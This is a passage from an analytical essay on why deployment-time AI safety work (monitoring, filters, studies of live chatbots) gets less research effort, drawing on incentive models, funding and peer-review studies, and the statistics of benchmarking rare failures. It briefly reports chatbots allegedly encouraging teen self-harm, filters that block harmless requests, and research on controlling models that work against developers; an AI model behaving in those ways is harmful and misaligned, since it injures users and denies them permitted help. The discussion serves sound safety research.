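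News-based records can also be misleading about trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports, against better data on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision and the miles they drive. The correlation between the monthly number of reported collisions and the number of incidents in the database was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also used each source to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of phases agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

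The mileage figures matter because more driving produces more incidents even if the cars are no more dangerous. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. The equivalent of miles might be conversations for chatbots and completed tasks for agents. No public body collects these figures the way California collects mileage.

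Even perfect incident data would leave a difficulty that medicine largely avoids. Research on glaucoma is mostly meant to reduce the burden of glaucoma, but a single AI harm could be reduced by better training, better testing or better safeguards. The burden belongs to the harm, and the researcher has to choose between ways of reducing it. A useful measure would therefore estimate, for each topic,

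value of one more project = sum over harms of (number of uses × average harm per use × fraction of that harm the project would prevent)

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a year with medical chatbots and 1 in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, for a total of 1,000 injuries. If a $1 million project on training would prevent 2% of those injuries and a $1 million project on monitoring would prevent 3%, the next $1 million should go to monitoring, even if past training research did far more good in total.

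Expert opinion is the closest available guide to the last term in the formula. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. *Importance* was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

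Monitoring AI agents came fourth, with a score of 19.7. Iterated distillation and amplification, a method for training models on tasks that people struggle to judge, scored about 12.9 with the same number of raters. But not all deployment-time work scored well. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, was rated more important than agent monitoring (4.75 to 4.67), but its tractability rating was only 2.75, so it scored about 13.1. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which are mostly pre-release tests, made up six of the top ten areas.

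The survey is modest evidence that agent monitoring deserved more money in early 2025. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and nine rated agent monitoring. Respondents chose to rate areas they knew, so they may have favoured their own work. The survey also left out research on AI's effects on society, and its threshold for severe harm excluded most of the everyday failures that deployment studies find.

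The two ratings don't quite measure the value of the next project either. Importance is rated for solving a whole problem, but $10 million might solve only a small part of it. Researchers could get closer to Peirce's test by naming one harm, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, and asking experts how much of it $10 million would prevent if spent on training, testing or safeguards during deployment.

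## What academic careers and AI companies reward

A researcher may be better off writing another training paper even if another deployment study would do more good. Hiring committees, funders, reviewers and employers reward some kinds of work more than others, and a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in how much effort each kind receives.

### A worker with two tasks

The standard account of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers with several tasks, some of which an employer can measure more easily than others. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may work harder at teaching the basic skills in the test, but partly by spending less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover.

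A machine learning researcher may face a similar choice between improving a training method, which a benchmark can score within weeks, and studying a safeguard in a live product. Call the effort spent on these e₁ and e₂, and suppose that the cost to the researcher is

C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task costs more than the last. The final term makes the tasks compete: when γ is positive, work on one raises the cost of work on the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it. With rewards w₁ and w₂, this gives

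w₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and w₂ = e₂ + γe₁

and therefore

e₁ = (w₁ − γw₂) / (1 − γ²) and e₂ = (w₂ − γw₁) / (1 − γ²)

Suppose γ is 0.5, training work earns a reward of 1 and deployment work earns 0.6. Then e₁ = 0.7 / 0.75 = 0.93 and e₂ = 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13, a split of 7 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how much either kind of work helps a career.

The split is so uneven because the researcher is already busy with training work. At 0.93 units of training work, the effort of even the first hour of deployment work offsets 0.47 of the 0.6 reward, leaving only 0.13 to justify doing any more. If the tasks didn't compete (γ = 0), the researcher would split effort in proportion to the rewards, 1 to 0.6.

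| Reward for deployment work (training work earns 1) | Effort on training | Effort on deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | no deployment work |

The three counts of papers from 2026 found ratios from about 2 to 12. In this example, rewards for deployment work between about 0.8 and 0.56 would produce that whole range, so a lopsided ratio doesn't show that the field holds deployment work in contempt. Small increases in that reward could also matter a lot, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the effort on deployment. These results depend on how strongly the tasks compete. With γ at 0.2, rewards of 1 and 0.6 give a split of only 2.2 to 1. If studying real failures gave a researcher ideas for better training, γ could be negative, and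 a reward for either task would encourage both.

An employer who can't measure the second task can still protect it by paying less for the first. Suppose each task is worth 1 per unit of effort to the employer, and the worker does some of the second out of interest. If γ is 0.5, the best reward for the first task is 0.5 per unit of effort, half of what it is worth, even if the employer can measure it perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers do better to split such work between two people, giving one the easily measured tasks and the other the rest.

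This theory's account of workers fits academic research better than its account of employers. A researcher can respond to rewards much as a teacher does, but no single employer sets the reward for a research topic. That reward depends on separate decisions by hiring committees, funders and conference reviewers, none of whom can lower the reward for training papers by acting alone.

### Races to publish first

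Deployment work might earn researchers less credit partly because it is slower. A researcher who waits six months for records from a live product may lose the credit to someone who tested a similar idea on a public dataset in three weeks. The best evidence on how such races affect research comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of protein structures. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so this measure of quality doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions or citations. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before it began, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects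 at the 10th.

High-potential protein-structure projects were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Little of the quality gap seems to come from important proteins being harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, the gap shrank by only about 10%. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures for others to use. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as potential rose, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential structures than on others. In a survey experiment covering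 several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had many rivals worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

Later teams replaced most of the poor structures with better ones. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The actual penalty for coming second is smaller than scientists think. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines 1,611 races in which teams had independently deposited the same structure before any rival's became public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44% of the combined total. But the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that the penalty was 59%. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission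 and publication at 27%, while the archive suggests about 3%. In the two-task model, researchers respond to the reward they expect, so an exaggerated fear of losing can distort their choices as much as a real penalty.

These studies measured how scientists carry out projects they have already chosen. They didn't measure whether scientists avoid slow topics, so it is an inference that the races that led to hurried protein structures also lead to fewer deployment studies. Races should matter less to a researcher with sole access to a product's records, because no rival can do the same study. The pressure is probably strongest on people outside companies, who mostly work with data that anyone can download.

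### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would probably end if he didn't get strong results in time. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

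Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to introduce the more general question of whether researchers take more risks when their funding doesn't punish failure. They compared two ways of funding US biologists. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project, and its reviewers often want to see preliminary results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects. Its appointments last five years and are usually renewed at least once. Researchers regard the first review as lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

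Because HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same subfields and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to those who most resembled HHMI's appointees and compared how each group's output changed over time.

The HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. The additional failures are hard to explain if the institute simply picked people who were about to become more successful. Their research topics also changed more after the appointment, judging by the keywords on their papers.

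The comparison was not randomised, and HHMI may have selected scientists for promise that the data don't capture. Its scientists may also have had more money, and the prestige of the appointment could have attracted citations. The study also cannot separate the effects of longer funding, lenient reviews and the freedom to change direction, because HHMI offers all three together.

A well-designed study of a live AI system can still fail because the company withdraws its cooperation or replaces the product halfway through. Grant reviewers who ask for preliminary results make such studies harder to fund, because a researcher may need the grant to negotiate access to the records. The biology results make it plausible that short grants for fixed projects discourage this work. They don't show that AI researchers with longer grants would choose to study deployment, since someone with five years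 of freedom might just as well work on the theory of neural networks.

### Cancer trials and research that has to wait

The evidence most relevant to deployment research comes from drug companies. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* whether companies avoid research that takes a long time to show results. Trials of a new cancer drug usually have to show that it helps patients live longer, so they take longer when patients would survive for many years without it.

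They give two trials of prostate cancer treatments as an example. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early-stage cancer. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. Apart from other delays and the partial extensions the law allows, a company would have about 17 years to sell the first treatment without competition but only 2 for the second.

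Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973–2011 with 201 patient groups, defined by type and stage of cancer. A group had 8.7% fewer trials for every 10-percentage-point increase in its five-year survival rate. Trials rarely tested drugs for the very earliest stage of cancer. About 500 trials tried to prevent cancer, while over 17,000 treated cancers that had come back.

This pattern could have another cause, such as a shortage of good ideas for treating early cancers. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which US regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. A company can measure these *surrogate endpoints* long before it could show longer survival. Among these cancers, the groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. These cancers also had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same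 survival rate.

Shorter trials are better for everyone, so public funders would also favour them to some extent. Budish and colleagues therefore compared trials by who paid for them. Both public and private funders ran fewer trials when patients lived longer, but the drop was steeper for private funders. The records named a sponsor for only about half of the trials. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial, which fits the same pattern. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long delays.

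Some deployment researchers have to wait for outcomes too. Nobody can learn in a week whether a year of talking to a chatbot leaves people more isolated, or whether bank staff stop checking an assistant's work once they trust it. Simulated users and test questions serve as surrogate endpoints, because researchers can get results from them before the real outcome is known. Blood counts are a good substitute because doctors broadly agree that they track survival. The comparison with 451 real people showed that simulated customers are less reliable.

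The parallel has limits. A drug company can't sell its product until the trial ends, but an AI company can sell a chatbot while collecting the records for a study, so waiting costs it much less. Patents explain part of the problem in medicine, though Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from patents rather than impatience within companies. Patents probably matter little to a study of how often a filter fails. Many deployment studies are also quick, because a popular chatbot produces millions of conversations in a short time. The cancer evidence applies best to harms that build up slowly in the same person, and hardly at all to rare failures that a large sample reveals in days.

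Companies replace their AI models often, so a two-year study may end with a precise account of a fault in a model that nobody uses any more. Reviewers and employers may then value the study less, even if the next model has the same fault.

### How reviewers judge machine learning papers

Conference papers matter a great deal to careers in machine learning, so reviewers' preferences affect how much researchers gain from working on a topic. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reviewers rely too much on whether a new method beats existing ones. Official guidelines also list significance, relevance and originality, but these are harder to judge than whether a method scores higher. Karl and colleagues think this reliance on scores discourages researchers from re-testing existing methods, which is much of the work in a deployment study.

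Karl and colleagues cite a review of AI models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The review found 2,212 studies and examined the 62 most promising in detail, and none of the models was fit for clinical use. This shows how far published performance can be from practical value. It doesn't show that reviewers rejected more useful work, and Karl and colleagues make an argument about reviewers but don't measure their decisions. They admit that some of their own papers had been rejected for lacking competitive results.

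The reviewing workload has since grown. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, report that the 2026 ICLR conference received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. They used a mathematical model to study what can happen when authors and overworked reviewers adapt to each other. In the model, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and more exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful reading and quick judgements based on outward signs of quality.

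Suppose that playing safe earns an author 0.2 less than exploring when every review is careful, but 0.3 more when every review is quick. If y is the share of quick reviews, the advantage of playing safe is

−0.2 + 0.5y

and it becomes positive once y passes 40%. Reviewers have a similar tipping point, because a flood of safe papers leaves them less time for each one. When both groups are past their tipping points, each keeps the other there. Cutting quick reviews from 70% to 50% would then achieve nothing lasting, because authors would still gain by playing safe and the old habits would return. Temporary support for careful reviewing could have a permanent effect, but only if it were large enough to push the community back past the tipping point.

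Liu and colleagues' model uses illustrative numbers to show how such a trap could persist. The evidence they cite from other studies is about novelty. In one experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, highly novel proposals received lower scores. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, while the language model GPT-4o was not. If reviewers increasingly rely on language models, unusual work could become less likely to pass review.

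Reviewers might mark down deployment studies because they often propose no new method and because a reviewer can't rerun an analysis of private conversations. But deployment studies might also stand out among thousands of similar papers on training. None of the studies cited above compares how reviewers treat the two topics. ICLR publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers, so a team could compare its acceptance rates for deployment and training papers. That comparison would still miss studies that researchers never started because they expected a rejection.

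### What companies gain by studying their products

Companies don't depend on conference papers the way academics do. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues asked how each kind of safety research could benefit an AI company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation or making its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff, partly because growing profits might weaken those values' influence.

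Reinforcement learning from human feedback did well on all three. It made chatbots less likely to offend people or give illegal advice, and its largest benefit was making them much more helpful. In the two-task model, this work has an unusually high reward because it makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues saw less to gain from research on controlling models that might work against their developers. They thought this research had little publicity value and noted that no regulation required it, though it might allow a company to use a model it couldn't otherwise trust.

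A good filter on a system already in use protects a company's reputation and may help it obey the law, though a filter that blocks harmless requests makes the product less useful. Monitoring helps engineers find what to fix. Companies therefore have solid reasons to build filters and monitor their systems, but much weaker reasons to publish the results.

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for keeping safety research private. Publishing a method may help competitors, and describing the attacks that a defence can't stop may help attackers. Writing a paper also takes engineers' time away from other work. Research can create legal risk too, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew that its product might be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues raised this point about experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave, but it applies more strongly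 to a study of real customers, which could document actual harm. But a company that never looks for problems might have to explain in court why it didn't.

Strauss and colleagues regard secrecy about deployed systems as a rational response to lawsuits and competition. A company's detailed logs can contain evidence of bias, leaks of private data or manipulation of users, which no company wants to advertise. As evidence of the legal risk, they cite cases against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers, and nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. They conclude that the companies with the best data on harm have the least incentive to study it in public.

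Strauss and colleagues counted papers, but their account of the motive is an inference. They also suggest a second cause, that many people at these companies think the greatest danger comes from what future models might do on their own. People who believe this would work on training and testing even if there were no lawsuits, so a count of papers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The comparison with universities also casts doubt on the legal explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots and face little risk of such lawsuits, yet only 6% of their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk areas of deployment, compared with 4% for companies. If legal risk were the main cause, the gap should be wider. Companies could still be unwilling to publish while universities are unable to get the data, but a shared cause, such as reviewers' tastes, would explain the figures just as well.

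### Neglected or unpublished

A low share of papers could also mean that companies do plenty of deployment research without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues say that companies neglect deployment risks, but also that they collect exhaustive records of prompts, errors and user behaviour. Both can be true, since a company may store logs that nobody studies.

Some published work shows that companies do more than store the records. OpenAI, for example, needed a way to label live conversations on a large scale when it checked its forecasts of misbehaviour against real traffic. Anthropic has published Clio, a tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, and a report on criminals and political operators who misused Claude. Strauss and colleagues fairly object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not the businesses that build products on its models, though their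 criticism is also evidence that the monitoring exists.

These companies have also published unflattering results, including OpenAI's worst forecast and the high ratings Claude's users gave to potentially distorting conversations. Fear of lawsuits evidently doesn't stop all such publications. But companies decide what to release, so readers can't tell from a few candid papers how much other work exists or whether the worst findings stay private.

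More staff and money would help if companies neglect the work, but if they do it and keep it private, getting them to publish more would help other firms. The existing evidence doesn't show which problem is bigger, though the OpenAI and Anthropic examples make it unlikely that the largest companies do almost nothing.

### Measured and inferred links

The causal evidence on how rewards affect research comes from biology and medicine. For AI, researchers have counted papers and proposed explanations, but they have not measured how rewards affect the choice between studying training and studying deployment.

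| Proposed link | Evidence | Status for deployment-time safety |
|---|---|---|
| Competition to publish first makes work faster and poorer | Measured in structural biology, with a supporting survey experiment | Inferred |
| Longer, more forgiving funding encourages new directions | Measured in the life sciences, without randomisation | Inferred |
| Companies avoid studies that take years to show results | Measured in cancer trials | Inferred, and likely only for slow-building harms |
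| Reviewers prefer papers that report better scores | Argued by Karl and colleagues | Not measured |
| Companies publish few papers on high-risk uses | Counted by Strauss and colleagues | Measured, using a rough keyword search |
| Legal risk causes companies to publish so little | Argued from lawsuits and commercial interest | Inferred, and weakened by the similar figure for universities |
| Companies do deployment research that they don't publish | Suggested by the methods behind a few published studies | Likely, but of unknown size |

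## How benchmarks favour problems that can be scored before release

Machine learning reviewers who look for better scores usually rely on benchmarks, which researchers can run long before anyone uses the system. Many problems that appear only in use are hard to turn into benchmarks.

### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks became standard in AI because funders wanted evidence of progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that early AI researchers promised DARPA, the US military research agency, far more than they delivered. In the late 1980s DARPA moved the field to narrow tasks with public data, and tested programs on examples the programs had not seen.

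Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into a learning problem (what the model must predict), a standard dataset split into training and evaluation examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for example, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small image, and the metric is the percentage of digits a model gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%.

A benchmark score is an average over the n evaluation examples:

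average error = (1/n) × sum of ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to example x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The average predicts the model's error on new cases if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the examples are drawn independently from one fixed population, and there are enough examples. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient, but all three can fail once a system is in use.

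### Where deployment problems don't fit

In the invented abstract, automatic alerts on the retailer's chatbot missed a third of the conversations with wrong refund advice. Turning those alerts into a benchmark would be difficult at every step.

The learning problem needs a correct label for each conversation. But the same refund advice can be right at one shop and wrong at another, and how much harm it does depends on whether the customer acts on it. Benchmark designers usually avoid such complications. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% used isolated, single-turn exchanges and 81% covered only predefined, known risks. By contrast, people monitor live systems partly to find problems that nobody predicted.

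Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 89% use fixed data. This is a problem because users, attackers and products change. The retailer may revise its refund policy, and a customer whose request is blocked may try different words. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in production that is retrained when new threats appear. Each round of training starts again from the base model, uses examples kept from all the earlier rounds, and includes a check that the filter has not become worse at stopping old threats. The paper covers six rounds, and a fixed test set could represent the threats of only one of them.

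Public test data can also influence the models they are used to test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters' accuracy on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts. It may have learned patterns common in public benchmarks, but the new prompts were also subtler, so the gap doesn't measure that effect alone.

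A metric has to reduce different failures to one number. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Pass/fail rates also don't reflect how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the request's frequency in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations and sexual-content requests made up 5.93%, so the formula gives about 1 self-harm failure and 900 sexual-content failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, but it doesn't follow from their formula and inputs.) The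 self-harm failures could still matter more, because the formula leaves out severity.

The number of users matters too. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. They put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. After adjusting for use and for how poor the answers were, they estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times that from the Anthropic model. These estimates rest on rough assumptions about use and don't measure actual injuries, but they show how models with the same failure rate can pose very different risks to the public.

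Finally, a leaderboard ranks systems on the same test. Two retailers have different customers and policies, so one retailer's alerts may miss fewer errors only because the task is easier.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Serious failures may be too rare for a test set of ordinary size to reveal. If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

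n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 470,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Yearly failures at this rate in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 100,000 |
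| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 100 |

A perfect score on a 1,000-question benchmark rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 330. A system that fails once in 100,000 conversations would get a perfect score 99% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would get one 98% of the time. A tester would need about 2.4 million trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level.

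The test conversations also need to be independent, because 300,000 variations on 300 basic prompts provide much less information than 300,000 unrelated conversations. Someone then has to judge the results, and reading 300,000 conversations at a minute each would take 5,000 hours. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms in a set containing perhaps three real failures.

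A live service supplies the trials without extra effort. One with 10 million conversations a year would have 300,000 in about 11 days, though they would still need to be judged. This is a strong argument for studying rare failures after release as well as before.

Researchers can get more out of a small test by measuring how close each answer came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output. A prompt that a model almost always refuses may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They converted each probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and found that at the dangerous end of the scale the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a simple pattern:

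log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extended it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as users' prompts. In these misuse experiments, the "deployment" was a larger batch of prompts from the same language model that generated the test prompts, so the forecasts weren't tested on users who change their behaviour.

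### Evidence that benchmarks steer research

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of how researchers use datasets, covers 2015 to 2020, before chatbots transformed the field. It uses an online catalogue of machine learning papers to study 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition. It measures how concentrated each community's dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one.

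After adjusting for each community's size and age, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The median reached 0.60 in 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use across the catalogue. Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. For instance, they tested their methods on data made for image generation in only 7.5% of papers on that task.

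The trend towards concentration was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on the statistical model used. This matters because most current safety research is about language models. Koch and colleagues also note that some concentration is healthy, since a community has to agree on a test before it can compare results.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews, archives and counts of papers up to 2021 to argue that benchmarks helped narrow AI research to one approach, building ever-larger neural networks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on the image benchmark ImageNet. Papers on neural networks then multiplied, while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks contributed because the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the method that already had the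 best score.

But they also credit faster chips, larger datasets and investment by technology companies. Neural networks were also better at many tasks, so researchers might have switched to them under any sensible system of evaluation. It is plausible that benchmarks narrowed the field, but we can't separate their effect from these other causes using this history alone.

More recent measurements are mixed. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored institutions on the citations and online popularity of the public language model benchmarks they had helped create. The Gini coefficient of these scores was 0.89, even though the number of organisations building models had grown rapidly. This figure measures the influence of benchmark makers, so it doesn't extend the earlier figures on how researchers use datasets.

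Companies' announcements show much less agreement on what to test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Benchmark use is also scattered in some academic fields. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on models for satellite images and similar data. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of the evaluations.

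However, benchmarks as a whole have become more prominent. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), papers presenting benchmarks rose from 10% of its sample in 2022 to 18% in 2025, though the 2025 data cover only part of the year. For deployment-time safety, this growth may matter more than whether researchers share the same few datasets, because a field with many different tests can still neglect live systems if all the tests run before release.

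### What reviewers expect in different fields

Interviews suggest that the pressure to report competitive scores varies by field. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. One described reviewers asking why a paper hadn't used larger models, which an academic budget couldn't cover.

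The two researchers in human–computer interaction reported no such expectation, and one said that their field accepts papers that don't use the newest models. The two in systems and privacy felt no leaderboard pressure either, because reviewers in those fields look for theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs.

The interviews can't establish how whole fields behave, because they covered only eight people, mostly students, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. They were also about choosing language models, not research topics. But they are consistent with the possibility that deployment studies are judged more fairly at conferences on security or human–computer interaction, which the counts from 2026 mostly left out.

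Some researchers want reviewers to change what they ask for. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) warns that routine requests to compare a method with the latest best result can push authors to pursue fragile leaderboard positions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) proposes that each area publish its own criteria, so reviewers could judge a systems paper on its engineering and reproducibility. Similar criteria for deployment studies might cover how the researchers sampled conversations and checked the labels.

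### Do benchmarks draw researchers away from deployment?

These studies show that benchmarks can concentrate work on particular datasets and that some reviewers expect competitive scores, but none measured whether benchmarks reduce deployment-time research. The claim that researchers would study live systems more if benchmarks mattered less is therefore an inference. It fits the heavy use of automated metrics in safety papers and the two-task model, in which effort moves towards whatever is easier to reward. But researchers without access to live systems would rely on benchmarks even if reviewers valued both kinds of evidence equally.

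Benchmarks also have advantages. Once a well-funded institution has paid to collect and label the data, anyone can test an idea on them. Shared scores also let strangers compare their work. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recalled a field so small that everybody at a conference knew everybody else. Some thought benchmarks spread because the field had grown too large to keep track of progress through personal contacts. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that the field puts too much weight on leaderboards, but credits them with showing where and how well a method works.

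Benchmarks may also attract people to safety research. Red-teaming has an obvious score, the percentage of attacks that succeed, and researchers can attack a freely available model without a company's permission. Silva and Oduro found more papers on red-teaming than on alignment training. Benchmarks probably contributed to that interest, though popular chatbots that people enjoyed tricking would have drawn researchers in anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026.

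Within deployment-time safety, researchers are also drawn to problems that are easy to score. Filters are easy to benchmark because a researcher can give each one the same list of messages and count its mistakes. Three 2026 papers that propose new filters, *ConsisGuard*, *GLiGuard* and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, all use a test set from OpenAI and versions of another called Aegis. Monitoring has no comparable set of shared tests, since much of it concerns what happens to a particular product over time. The conference tracker has almost four times as many papers on safeguards as on monitoring, and Silva and Oduro found almost seven times as many.

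This pattern suggests that benchmarks may steer researchers towards the parts of deployment-time safety that can be scored in advance, more than they keep researchers away from the subject altogether, which is the usual claim. The counts alone can't prove this, because researchers may also choose to study filters for their clear commercial use and simple definition.

### Do good scores predict performance in use?

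*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for filters and attack detectors, covers practical matters that many earlier tests left out. It compares 33 systems from 17 developers on the share of harmful messages they catch, the share of harmless ones they block, the delay they add and their cost. General-purpose language models usually detected jailbreaks better than specialised filters, but they were slower, and the leading commercial models cost 10 to 100 times as much. The top two specialised detectors did best at spotting hidden instructions planted to hijack a model.

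These results would help a bank or retailer narrow its choice. Whether they predict what happens after installation depends on how closely the test messages resemble the firm's own traffic. *BELLS-O* uses datasets built from handwritten prompts, selected outside examples and synthetic text.

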